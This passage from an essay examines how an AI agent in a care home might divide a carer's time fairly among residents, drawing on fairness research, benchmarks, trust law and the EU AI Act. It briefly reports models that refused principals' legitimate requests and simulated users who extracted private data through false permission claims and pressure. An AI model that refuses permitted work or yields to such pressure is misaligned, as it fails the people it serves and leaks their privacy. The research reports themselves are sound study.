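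The model's instructions in both tests were to choose at random if it found the two people equally suitable. Asking a language model to pick someone at random is therefore not good enough, and an agent that needs a lottery should use a random-number generator or have the care worker draw a name from a cup.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, randomly changing the names, ages and ethnic labels before the model saw them. The more they changed, the more evenly the model divided the work. This also suggests that the models were reacting to the profiles and not just to the order of the names. The original profiles differed in several ways at once, so the test cannot show which detail mattered. A home can go further and remove any detail irrelevant to the decision, but it cannot remove everything sensitive, because Ada's dementia is private and is also the reason she needs more time.

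### How people react to a machine's division

People seem to tolerate an unequal division better than a very small share. For *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 290 people online to play Tetris in pairs. An algorithm selected which player would place the next seven pieces. It learned which player scored more and favoured that player, but guaranteed each of them at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns.

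The weaker players trusted the system significantly more with a guarantee of 33% than with one of 25%. Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference could be due to chance. A larger guarantee did not significantly lower the teams' scores, perhaps because weaker players did worse per turn when they had few turns. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three guarantees. Some players thought it was right for the better player to play more, which makes sense in a game with a shared score. Cora and Ada have no shared score, so Cora may be less understanding.

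A guarantee of this kind would fix the worst feature of the greatest-total rule, which is that it leaves Ada out. If each resident gets at least 15 minutes of the hour and the rest goes wherever it adds most, the final levels are 17.5, 50 and 100, and the total falls only from 175 to 167.5.

Timing also affects how fair a division seems. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people played Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped one side more than the other, either early or late in the game. Participants rated the second robot's fairness at several points, and their ratings varied with when the unequal help came. A rota that comes out even over a month may therefore feel unfair for most of that month, so short cycles are better, particularly for somebody who will not remember last week's turn.

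An outsider's view of fairness may not match that of the people affected. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) took a measure of fairness based on people's abilities, which had matched observers' judgements, and added people's preferences to it. They ran 500,000 simulated teams, then tested the new measure with six people, who decorated virtual cookies while a simulated robot assigned the tasks. The measure did not always agree with what these people felt was fair. They tested a second version, which balanced efficiency against a different idea of equity, with seven people, and the results suggest that team members would find it fairer and prefer it. With so few participants the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to ask Ben and Cora whether they find a plan fair, even when the manager thinks it is.

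In all three experiments, adults played games with little at stake. They did not depend on the machine for company or for help at night, so their reactions may be a poor guide to what a frightened resident would feel or dare to say.

### A plan for the care worker's hour

The agent should not leave the division to its language model. It can use the model to find out what each person needs, then run a short, ordinary program that applies a rule the home chose in advance. The program receives no names or complaint records, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

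For this hour, I would guarantee each resident some time and give the rest to the worst off. Medicine, pain relief and trips to the toilet come first and do not count towards anyone's share. Each resident then gets 15 minutes, and the last 15 go to Ada, who starts lowest. She ends at 25, Ben at 45 and Cora at 80. The total is 150, ten points less than under equal shares, but that seems fair because Ben and Cora can ask for company at other times and Ada can't.

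The plan also works fairly well if the numbers are wrong. It requires only a judgement about who is having the worst evening, not an estimate of how much anyone gains per minute. If that judgement is mistaken, everyone still gets at least a quarter of an hour. The care worker should still look in on Ada first. If she is asleep, her half hour can go to Ben and Cora.

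## Deciding how much each person's interests count

The plan for the care worker's hour gives Ada twice as much time as Ben, although he gains twice as much from each minute. This split reflects a judgement that a small improvement for Ada matters more than a larger one for Ben. An agent makes choices like this all night, and it will treat people inconsistently unless somebody has written the judgement down, usually as a weighted sum.

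### The weighted sum and its limits

Yang and colleagues, who tested office assistants with several users, give a version of the formula that also suits a care home. The agent picks the action *a* that makes

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

as large as possible, choosing only from a set *F* of permitted actions. *U*₁(*a*) is the benefit that the first person gets from the action, and *w*₁ is the weight that this benefit carries. If every weight is one, the agent simply looks for the greatest total. In the office version, *F* leaves out any action that puts a junior's request above a conflicting one from a senior, or that reveals information to someone who may not have it. A care home would leave out other things, such as locking a resident in, skipping a medicine or repeating what someone said in a private session.

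A limit works differently from a very large weight. Suppose each of ten neighbours loses three points of sleep when Ada walks, and Ada would lose 25 points if the agent locked her in. With equal weights, the agent locks her in because the neighbours' total loss of 30 is greater than her 25. Doubling Ada's weight prevents this only until a seventeenth neighbour starts losing sleep. If locking her in is outside *F*, the agent doesn't do it, however many neighbours lose sleep.

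Limits can conflict, though. A home with one care worker at night cannot guarantee both that Ada is never locked in and that she never enters Ben's room. If no action satisfies every limit, the formula has no answer, and the agent should take the safest reversible step and call the care worker. Keeping the limits few and specific helps, because a broad one such as "No resident may be distressed" would rule out almost everything the agent could do.

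### Weights in the care worker's hour

In the earlier example, a minute of the care worker's time adds half a point for Ada, one for Ben and two for Cora, who can use only 25 minutes. Ada therefore comes first only if her interests count more than twice as much as Ben's and more than four times as much as Cora's. The table keeps Ben's and Cora's weights at one and changes only Ada's.

| Ada's weight | Minutes (Ada, Ben, Cora) | Final levels (Ada, Ben, Cora) |
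|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 0, 35, 25 | 10, 65, 100 |
| Between 2 and 4 | 35, 0, 25 | 27.5, 30, 100 |
| More than 4 | 60, 0, 0 | 40, 30, 50 |

Raising Ada's weight from 1.9 to 2.1 moves 35 minutes from Ben to her, yet nobody could defend a weight that precisely. The jump happens because the weights stay fixed while people's situations change, so Ada's tenth minute counts as much as her first.

The home can avoid this by lowering each person's weight as their evening improves. The simplest weight is one divided by the person's current level. At the start, Ada counts three times as much as Ben (1/10 against 1/30) and five times as much as Cora, which is enough to get her the first minute. Her weight drops as she settles, and the others begin to receive time. Ada, Ben and Cora end with 25, 15 and 20 minutes, the same as under the Nash product of levels, because maximizing that product is equivalent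 to using these weights.

### Comparing one person's suffering with another's

All this assumes that Ada's 10, Ben's 30 and Cora's 50 are on the same scale. They might not be if the agent got these numbers by asking each person to rate the evening. Cora has been depressed for so long that she may give a 50 to an evening Ben would give a 20.

A common solution is to make each person's scores for the options add up to the same total. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which studies a robot that serves several people, assumes that each person's benefits from all the options add up to one. The 100 points that Ben and Cora each divided in the television dispute work the same way. This stops anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, and it does little harm when the stakes are similar. But suppose Ben has chest pain and Cora wants to chat with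 the nurse. If each puts 90 points on seeing the nurse now and 10 on seeing her later, the agent will treat their claims as equal.

Another solution is to use only the order in which each person ranks the options. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives two reasons for this: it is questionable whether one person's strength of preference can be compared directly with another's, and a system that tries to compare them may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they can't distinguish chest pain from wanting a chat, since Ben and Cora both rank "now" first.

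Comparing different people's needs is difficult, but a care worker does it when she goes first to the man with chest pain, and she would be negligent if she refused to. She can reliably recognise large differences in need. The agent could do the same by sorting needs into a few broad classes, for example danger or severe pain, then fear and distress, then discomfort, then preference. It would put one person ahead of another only when their needs were in different classes, and treat needs in the same class as equal. It should use the same kinds of evidence for everyone, such as hours awake, meals missed and what a carer who knows the person has noticed. Facial expressions are poor evidence because carers can misread them, as happens to people with Parkinson's disease.

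A home can also check how much a decision depends on the exact scores. The plan for the hour gives Ada the last 15 minutes whether she starts at 5, 10 or 25, because the plan depends only on her being below Ben. If a small change in someone's score would reverse a decision, the agent should split the resource or let people take turns.

### Whether vulnerability should raise a weight

It seems natural to give a vulnerable person's interests more weight. Ada cannot ring for help, argue or arrange company for tomorrow, so a bad decision harms her more than someone who can.

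But that is a reason to measure the harm properly. If being left alone frightens Ada for three hours and Ben for ten minutes, she already benefits more from company, and giving her interests extra weight because she has dementia would count the same fact twice. Giving extra weight for vulnerability in general would also require the home to rank its residents, and none of the three is the most vulnerable overall. Ben is the most likely to break a hip, Ada to go unheard, and Cora to give up what she needs.

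Limits, such as basic care and the guaranteed 15 minutes in the plan for the hour, are better at protecting people from the worst outcomes. The home can set them in advance, with families and advocates present, and Ada can benefit from them without having to win an argument. The drawback is that the guaranteed time may go to someone who gains little from it.

However, a limit guarantees Ada only the minimum, which may still leave her much worse off than everyone else. The agent should therefore give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, based on how badly they are doing now rather than on a diagnosis. Ada would get this weight on a bad evening, as would Cora on an evening when she is the one in despair. The agent should also look harder for evidence about more vulnerable people, because the scores are most likely to be wrong for those who cannot describe their needs.

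### When people exaggerate

When scores decide who gets help, people have a reason to misreport them. Suppose the home uses maximin, and Ben reports a starting level of 10 when it is really 30. The agent now believes that he and Ada both start at 10, and it divides the hour so that their levels appear to rise together.

| | Ben reports 30 | Ben reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's minutes | 6.7 | 20 |
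| Ben's true final level | 36.7 | 50 |
| Ada's minutes | 53.3 | 40 |
| Ada's final level | 36.7 | 30 |

Ben triples his time, and all of the extra minutes come from Ada's share. He may be sincere, since a frightened man can feel that his evening could not be worse. Understating how bad things are is just as harmful, and probably more common among people who fear being a burden. Under the Nash product of levels, if Cora reports a level of 70 when her true level is 50, she gets 13.3 minutes instead of 20.

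A cleverer formula will not remove the incentive to misreport what one wants. Fickinger and colleagues study multi-principal assistance games, in which a robot acts for several people and must learn what each wants from their behavior. They apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. Roughly, a rule that makes honesty everyone's best strategy, whatever they want, must either allow at most two outcomes or let one person decide. Adding chance permits only lotteries over rules much like these. Equal shares avoid the problem because nobody's report changes anything, but this also means the agent cannot adjust the shares when people report different needs.

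In a small simulated grid world, a robot learned from two people's movements. One person could pull the robot's later behaviour towards what they wanted by moving as if they cared about something more than they did. A computer quickly found a path that misled the robot in this way, so this kind of manipulation is not hard to work out.

As a defence, they propose learning from choices that have consequences for the person making them. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues compared two kinds of vote among three people with three options. When a vote affected only the joint decision, a third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote dishonestly. When voters also experienced the option they voted for, and cared about that as much as about the joint decision, the share fell to a ninth.

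The agent could try this with Ben. If he says he badly needs the care worker's company, it can offer him time with her during his quiz show. If he gives up the show, his claim is more believable. The agent could also let residents take turns choosing the evening's activity for a few weeks, and learn from their choices before it plans any evenings itself. The longer residents have to live with their own choices, the less they gain by using them to mislead the agent about what to plan later.

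This defence has limits even in theory. If benefits are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the proof guarantees honesty only when people care more than 100 times as much about the direct consequences of their choice as about what the robot does afterwards. The researchers say that preventing manipulation in general is still an open problem. They also note that what people will pay is a poor guide to what they need when some are richer than others. In a care home, residents often differ in energy or confidence instead. Cora might give up nothing because she thinks she deserves nothing, and Ada cannot take part in the test.

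Limiting how much any report can change the outcome is therefore safer. Under the plan for the hour, Ben can gain at most the last 15 minutes by exaggerating, and Ada keeps her guaranteed share. A carer's observations can then settle who receives those 15 minutes. The agent should not accuse Ben of exaggerating, because if it is wrong, he may stop reporting real pain.

### Authority and interests

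Some people try to influence the agent through their position instead. Ada's daughter pays the bills and wants her mother to have the care worker first, while the manager wants a quiet corridor. Because both may give the agent some instructions, it could easily make the mistake of giving their wishes more weight when it compares everyone's interests.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) sets each user's weight in proportion to a score that rises with the user's authority. If a manager scores ten and Ada and Ben score one each, the manager's wish for a quiet corridor carries ten-twelfths of the total weight, and Ada's need to walk carries one-twelfth. This may be reasonable in a company, where employees work towards the company's goals, but a care home exists for its residents, who would rank lowest under this scheme.

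The agent should therefore keep its list of principals separate from its list of people whose wellbeing counts. As a principal, the manager can tell the agent which rooms the robot may enter, and a daughter with legal authority can make certain decisions for Ada, in Ada's interests. Every resident's wellbeing counts from the day they arrive, and paying for care does not make anyone's count for more. The daughter may pay for an extra hour with an aide, but she cannot pay for her mother to get priority with the care worker all the residents share.

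Confusing the lists can make a disagreement look like a conflict between two people's interests when only one person has anything at stake. In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts* (2024), Civit, Stower and colleagues imagine a home robot whose user asks for a soda after a nutritionist has told the robot that he should have less sugar. Their general options for such conflicts include following the expert, weighing the two preferences and choosing the stronger, and alternating between them in proportion to their weights. But only the user's interests are at stake here. The nutritionist's advice is evidence about his health, which the robot has to balance against his thirst, his pleasure and his right to choose. The compromises the paper suggests, such as offering water or agreeing on a limited number of sodas a week, make sense as ways to balance his own interests.

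Loyalty to a single principal would be the wrong goal for a care agent, though companies have good reasons to test for it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built 75 tasks in which an agent represents one person while talking to another whose interests may differ, such as a buyer who asks for the seller's lowest price. They ran 13 models on part of the set. Nine failed their principal in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their principal's legitimate requests. Efforts to reduce leaks tended to increase these refusals, and vice versa. An agent that did well on this test would protect the daughter's position against her mother if the daughter were its principal and Ada were the person it was talking to.

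### MUSES-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on their benchmark, MUSES-Bench. Each of its three tasks fixes in advance how much every user's wishes count.

| Task | What settles a conflict | What the best and other strong models did |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions from several employees | Rank, with the most senior first | Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for choosing the right instructions and 93.4 for carrying them out |
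| Guard restricted information | A list of who may see it | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for serving people with permission; GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9 |
| Schedule a meeting | Everyone counts equally, and all required people must be able to attend | GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases |

Choosing whose instructions to follow turned out to be a separate skill from carrying them out. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.4 for carrying out instructions but 39.1 for picking the right ones. A home that judges its agent by how well it carries out its stated plans could miss that it is following the wrong instructions.

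Privacy usually weakened as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds. Some simulated users falsely claimed to have permission, applied pressure or played a role to get the information. Few residents would use these tactics, but Cora may ask about Ben every day for a year, which is far more than ten rounds.

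An additional test kept the meeting's constraints the same but let a single organizer speak for everyone. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people, which is a reason to give an agent a separate, up-to-date summary of each resident.

Another test gave junior employees the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles. Three of the four models managed this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out instructions correctly 6.7 percentage points less often than when title and authority matched. It seems to have still relied partly on seniority. In a care home, an agent that did the same might defer to a visiting doctor about which film Cora should watch.

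Yang and colleagues say that their ranking is a benchmark setting rather than a recommendation, and that relying on seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power. An agent could get a perfect score on all three tasks and still neglect Ada, who has no rank and sends no requests.

The benchmark and the response to it are more useful for testing limits. Fan and colleagues enforce privacy and rank outside the language model. Ordinary software first works out what each user may see. The model then writes to each user separately, without access to the others' conversations, and a final check blocks any reply that contains forbidden information. In tests with four models, this prevented every leak in the privacy task and also served authorized users better. A care home could adopt the design and replace the weights, but the final check can miss leaks because it looks for particular words.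 For example, asking Cora "Could Ben have the robot between two and four?" uses no forbidden word but would still reveal when he is afraid.

### Combining rankings with the Habermas Machine

If comparing strengths of feeling is too unreliable, the agent can combine each person's ranking of the options. The best-tested AI system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. The system works like a mediator who sees each person alone and never brings them together.

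1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the leading drafts, which people then rank themselves.
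5. Everyone privately criticizes the winner. The system drafts new statements with the criticisms in view, and the group ranks those.

The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft wins if more people prefer it in every pairing. Sometimes no draft does this, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win, and picks the draft with the strongest chains to its rivals. Adding near-copies of a draft does not split its vote.

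The care home could use the same method for the corridor lights. Suppose Ada ranks the options bright, dim, off; Ben ranks them off, dim, bright; and Cora ranks them dim, off, bright. Dim beats each alternative by two to one, so it wins without anyone having to say how strongly they feel. But if the only options were bright and off, off would win by two to one, even if Ada might fall in the dark and the other two merely prefer it. The agent therefore has to remove unsafe options before anyone votes.

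The experiments compared the system's first statements with those of human mediators, who were participants with some training and a cash incentive. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. After the round of criticism, they preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of cases. Group members' views also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on a measure of agreement, but this didn't happen among people who only read one another's opinions.

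Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the minority influenced the result, by placing each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The round of criticism therefore gave minorities more influence than their share of the group, although opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

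The prediction is the weak point for Ada. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the second model may misread people who struggle to express themselves, and that the result will then favour more articulate people. It adds that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training data. The people in the experiments could correct a bad prediction by ranking the statements themselves and writing a criticism, but Ada would need help to do either.

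Critics also object to the system's goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private, and leaves people little to do except write and rate opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related argument from Volpe that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, never said discussion should aim at consensus. Ben and Cora might both accept a statement about the lounge without having spoken to each other, and be no better at handling their next quarrel. But privacy helps someone who is too frightened to disagree in front of the others.

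A group can also endorse a statement that doesn't resolve their conflict. All three residents might approve of "everyone deserves company in the evening", but the care worker would still have only one hour to divide among them. The method is more useful when the drafts are specific plans.

Later systems produce the drafts differently. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, point out that a fair vote cannot help someone if none of the drafts serves them. Their method represents each person with a language model given that person's opinion. It builds a statement piece by piece, searching for the wording most acceptable to the least satisfied model. The least satisfied did better than with the Habermas Machine, but they were models standing in for people. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that gives each person an AI representative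 to write and rank proposals on their behalf. Users can edit or withdraw what it writes, but this would do little for Ada, who might never notice that her representative had misunderstood her.

### The trustee's duty of impartiality

Lawyers faced the problem of one caretaker with several dependants long before computer scientists did. A trustee manages property for other people, the beneficiaries, whose interests often conflict. A typical trust pays its income to a widow for life and passes the capital to her children when she dies. Investments with high income and little growth favour the widow, while those with low income and high growth favour the children.

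Section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, requires a trustee to act impartially and give due regard to each beneficiary's interests, but the law gives no formula for weighing them. Due regard need not mean equal treatment. If the trust's main purpose is to support the widow, the trustee may favour her but must still consider how each choice affects the children.

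English courts also let trustees prefer some beneficiaries to others, if the trustees use their power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. On that basis, the Court of Appeal in *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999) upheld a decision by pension trustees to use a surplus to improve benefits for members who were still working and give nothing extra to those already retired.

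This standard suits an agent that has to favour someone. The agent can give Ada half of the care worker's hour and still be impartial, as long as it has considered how the plan affects Ben and Cora. It should take into account how distressed each of them is, how long they have waited and what else could help them, but not who complains the most, whose daughter pays or who is pleasant to talk to. The standard also covers cases that a weighted sum handles badly, such as that of a resident with only two weeks to live.

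The trustee's standard is much vaguer than a formula, and two careful trustees could reach opposite decisions that a court would uphold. An agent following only this standard might treat Ben differently from one night to the next. The home can use fixed limits and a simple rule for ordinary nights, and ask a person to apply the trustee's standard when the rule's result seems wrong.

Trustees must also put the beneficiaries' interests before their own, whereas the agent works for a home that saves money when residents ask for less. Beneficiaries who think a trustee has ignored them can demand information and go to court. Ada can do neither unless somebody tells her daughter or an advocate what the agent decided.

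## Explaining the decision and letting people challenge it

Ben may believe that the agent considered him and still think the plan for the care worker's hour is wrong. He asked first, and each minute helps him twice as much as it helps Ada. The agent cannot prove him wrong, because reasonable people defend different rules that lead to different plans. It can show him that the home chose the rule before anyone knew who would lose tonight, that the rule would favour him on an evening when he was worse off than Ada, and that a person will listen if he objects.

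### Whether a fair process makes a bad outcome easier to accept

People can see the same outcome as fair or unfair depending on how it was reached. Employees, for example, rate layoffs as fairer when the employer explains how it chose whom to dismiss. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this also works when an algorithm divides goods among people. In 23 groups of two to seven, 71 people spread points over snacks and drinks, and a program used the points to divide the items, which they could take home.

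Participants rated the fairness of the result three times. They first saw only who got what. Then they saw an explanation of the program's method and a table of everyone's points and items. Finally, they could try out other divisions, discuss them and change the result. This table's figures for all 71 people combine the paper's averages for those who were satisfied at first and those who were less satisfied.

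| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | Result only | After the explanation | After trying changes and talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, 44 people satisfied at first | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, 27 people less satisfied at first | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share, all 71 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Whole division, all 71 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The explanation alone did little. Some people were reassured to learn that a neighbour they had pitied had wanted the item he got. But others had assumed that everyone got their first choice, and now saw that somebody's total was a third of their own. The rise among the less satisfied was partly to be expected, since people selected for a low first rating tend to give a higher one next time. The averages for all 71 people avoid this problem, and they rose clearly only after people could try changes and talk.

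Only 22% of the groups changed the division. Many of the others looked for a better one and found none, or learned why somebody wanted an item. One participant was happy for another to have a snack once she heard it was for a flight. But every group went through all the stages in the same order, so time or conversation alone could explain some of the rise. The stakes were also low, and every participant was able to argue.

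Explanations had two side effects that would matter more in a care home. First, twelve people blamed a bad result on whoever had entered the points. One said, "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." By that reasoning, Cora, who asks for too little, would be blamed for her own short share. Second, eleven people found it hard to go against the program's scores. In one group, somebody wanted to give away their only item, but the group dropped the idea after a third person pointed out how far the giver's score would fall. The agent should therefore give Ben reasons in words, without a table of scores. A table would also expose Ada's bad evening.

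The evidence on human involvement is mixed. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) found that explanations made people feel better informed and that being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but it found no evidence that human oversight had either effect. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of government procedures without knowing the outcomes. People rated procedures with close human involvement as the fairest and fully automated ones as the least fair. Both studies measured how fair a procedure seems, not whether it makes good decisions.

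That difference also leads to the main objection to relying on process. If a courteous explanation makes people accept bad decisions, a home could improve its explanations without improving its decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that letting people explore alternatives can create an illusion of fairness. A home should count how often an objection changes something, as well as asking Ben whether he felt heard.

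### Ng's proposal

In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) proposes a procedure for robots that have to make somebody wait. Her example is a guide robot in a busy station, where a tourist wants directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet.

1. The station approves a short list of priority rules, such as urgent needs first, order of arrival, or extra weight for vulnerable people. It leaves out any discriminatory rule.
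2. Authorized staff choose one rule from the list for a period, such as a shift. They can change it only so often, which keeps the robot predictable.
3. The robot helps the person who lost the wallet. It tells the tourist that urgent needs come first at the moment and that it will come back to him next.
4. The tourist can object by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. He gets a short explanation and can ask for a member of staff, who can look at his case. The rule stays the same for everyone else.

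The robot also logs the rule, the wait, the objection and what came of it, so that somebody can review them later.

Ng rejects two simpler designs. One gives the robot a hidden default, which favors one side without anyone being told. The other lets every user change the robot's values, which invites pressure and quarrels and leaves people to settle ethical questions while they wait for help. Her procedure separates disputes about the rule, which need time and everyone's views, from disputes about a single case, which need an answer in minutes.

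A care home could use this approach with few changes. Its list of rules might include "longest wait first" for ordinary evenings and "hardest evening first" for bad ones, and leave out any rule based on who pays or complains. The home should word the rules carefully because the agent will say them aloud, and telling Ben that "residents with dementia come first tonight" would disclose a resident's diagnosis.

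Nobody has tested the proposal. Ng suggests comparing a silent robot with one that states its rule and one that also accepts objections, then checking whether people understand the rule and can object in time. She acknowledges that some groups may find it harder to object than others. In a care home, those groups are likely to include the people who most need to object. Ada would have to notice that she is waiting, remember for how long, understand that somebody chose to make her wait, and put her objection into words. Cora could do all of that but might still not object because she thinks she isn't worth the trouble.

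The agent should therefore start some reviews itself. Even if no one has complained, it could ask the care worker to look at the case whenever a resident has come last three evenings in a row or has waited more than 20 minutes while visibly distressed. The home can check whether this works by comparing who objects with who waits longest.

### Who sets the rule in a household

A household has no manager to approve a list. *One Body, Many Owners* (Hu, 2026) describes a family that shares one robot. A parent tells it to clean the kitchen while a frightened child asks it to stay. The robot might obey whoever spoke first, whoever pays the subscription or whoever is most vulnerable, or follow a neutral "family mode" that nobody quite chose. Hu offers an argument rather than data, but cites research on smart homes in which the person who installed the devices had an outsized say and the others seldom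 voiced privacy concerns.

Letting the subscriber decide is easiest for the company, which knows who pays and whom to hold responsible. It is also the option most likely to harm the disabled woman who shares a car with her husband, because the account is his. A family vote spreads the power more widely, but two healthy adults can outvote one grandmother every time. Letting the most vulnerable person decide would prevent that, but that person may be a baby or too ill to want the job, and being vulnerable does not make someone a fair judge of everyone else's needs.

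No single person should set all the rules. The manufacturer can set minimum rules that no account holder can switch off: danger comes first, nobody loses basic care, and everyone in the home can object and reach help without the subscriber seeing it. The family can choose the rest together, such as whether homework comes before cooking, and any member can ask to reopen a choice. Hu similarly wants households to have written rules about who can claim the robot's attention, how to appeal and who may revise the rules. Family decisions and appeals offer little protection when one person frightens the others into agreeing, so people in those homes must rely mainly on the manufacturer's minimum rules.

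### What the agent may decide alone

The more a decision harms the person who loses, and the harder it is to undo, the more it needs a human. In a care home, decisions might be divided between the agent and humans as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the agent passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is with the robot; which of two ordinary requests comes first | The agent, by the home's rule | An entry in the log for staff to read in the morning |
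| Whether to call for help in an emergency | The agent, at once | The place, the people and the danger |
| Whether to depart from the rule, or uphold an objection | The care worker | The rule, the objection, how each person is doing and how long the decision can wait |
| Whether to move or restrict a resident, or refuse a service | The manager or nurse, with the resident and, if needed, a relative or advocate | All of the above, what the home has already tried, and who disagrees |

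In a good *handover*, the agent first states the decision the human has to make and the deadline for making it. It separates what it observed from what it guessed, and leaves out private remarks that don't bear on the decision. It also makes the case for whoever would lose out under its own suggestion, since that person may not be there to make it. Finally, it says what it will do if nobody answers. On a busy night this fallback will often be what happens, so it should be the easiest option to reverse.

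### Queues and tired reviewers

Aid agencies face the same problem on a much larger scale. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents software that ranks households for humanitarian aid. The software may build a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those it should have reached. Nobody has yet trained AllotNet on real decisions, so there is no record of how its rule works in practice.

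The rule stops a machine from closing a case that no person has seen. But putting a case at the bottom of the queue can amount to rejecting it. If 100 households are waiting, there is money for 60, and the reviewer works down from the top, the last 40 get nothing even though the software rejected none of them. The reviewer should also look at some cases from the bottom before the money runs out.

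A second objection is that tired reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen. Nowak does not treat human oversight as a guarantee either. Suppose the agent in the care home sends the care worker 60 proposals a night, and three are wrong. At a minute each, reviewing them properly would take an hour that she needs for Ada, Ben and Cora, so she will probably approve them all unread. The three mistakes go through and are recorded as checked by a human. This is worse than no review because she may take the blame.

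Fewer reviews would work better. If the agent settles 54 small, reversible matters and sends her only the six most serious, she can spend five minutes on each of those and still save half an hour. Some mistakes among the 54 will go uncaught, but they will concern things like lamps and turns with the robot. The agent can show her the facts before its suggestion and ask her to give her reason in a few words. The manager can also test her with invented cases, some with a bad suggestion. If she approves the bad suggestions, the manager will know that the reviews are not protecting anyone.

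### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These duties include risk management, conformity assessment and registration, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, and human oversight, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists and Article 14 requires. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which uses count as high-risk. Three of those uses are close to the work of a care agent.

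In arbitration, mediation and other alternative dispute resolution, the Act covers systems that help the dispute-resolution body interpret facts and law or apply the law, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A voluntary agreement or non-binding recommendation normally has no legal effects, so Ben and Cora's settlement about the television is outside the Act. Under separate EU rules for consumer disputes, the parties must be told if a decision process is automated, and they may ask for a human to review the outcome.

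The Act covers systems that classify emergency calls, send out responders or prioritize emergency patients. The draft's examples include a chatbot that triggers emergency medical services in a medical institution. An agent that calls an ambulance might also be covered if a care home counts as a medical institution, but the example doesn't make clear whether it does.

For public benefits and services, the Act covers systems that public authorities, or organizations acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible or to grant, reduce or withdraw help. These services include long-term care, so the Act covers, for example, software that a local authority uses to ration home-care hours. It does not seem to cover a system that a private home uses to divide a care worker's hour among its own residents, even if the system used the same formula and the residents depended on it just as much. It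 covers an aid charity's system only when the charity acts for a public authority.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human reviews its decisions. The European Commission reasons that the review doesn't change the system's purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but not if the system profiles people.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification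 of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy. A home that buys an agent now should write human review and a right to object into the contract, because the law may never require either there.

### When Ben objects

At eight o'clock the care worker goes to Ada, who gets the first half hour under the plan. Ben has pressed his call button, and the agent tells him:

"The care worker is with someone else. She should be with you at about half past eight. Tonight, whoever is having the hardest evening goes first. If you feel unwell, or you think this is wrong, you can tell me and I'll let her know right away."

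The agent tells Ben how long he will wait, why, and what he can do about it. It doesn't name Ada, even if he can hear her through the wall. If the care worker is running late, the agent tells Ben before he has to ask.

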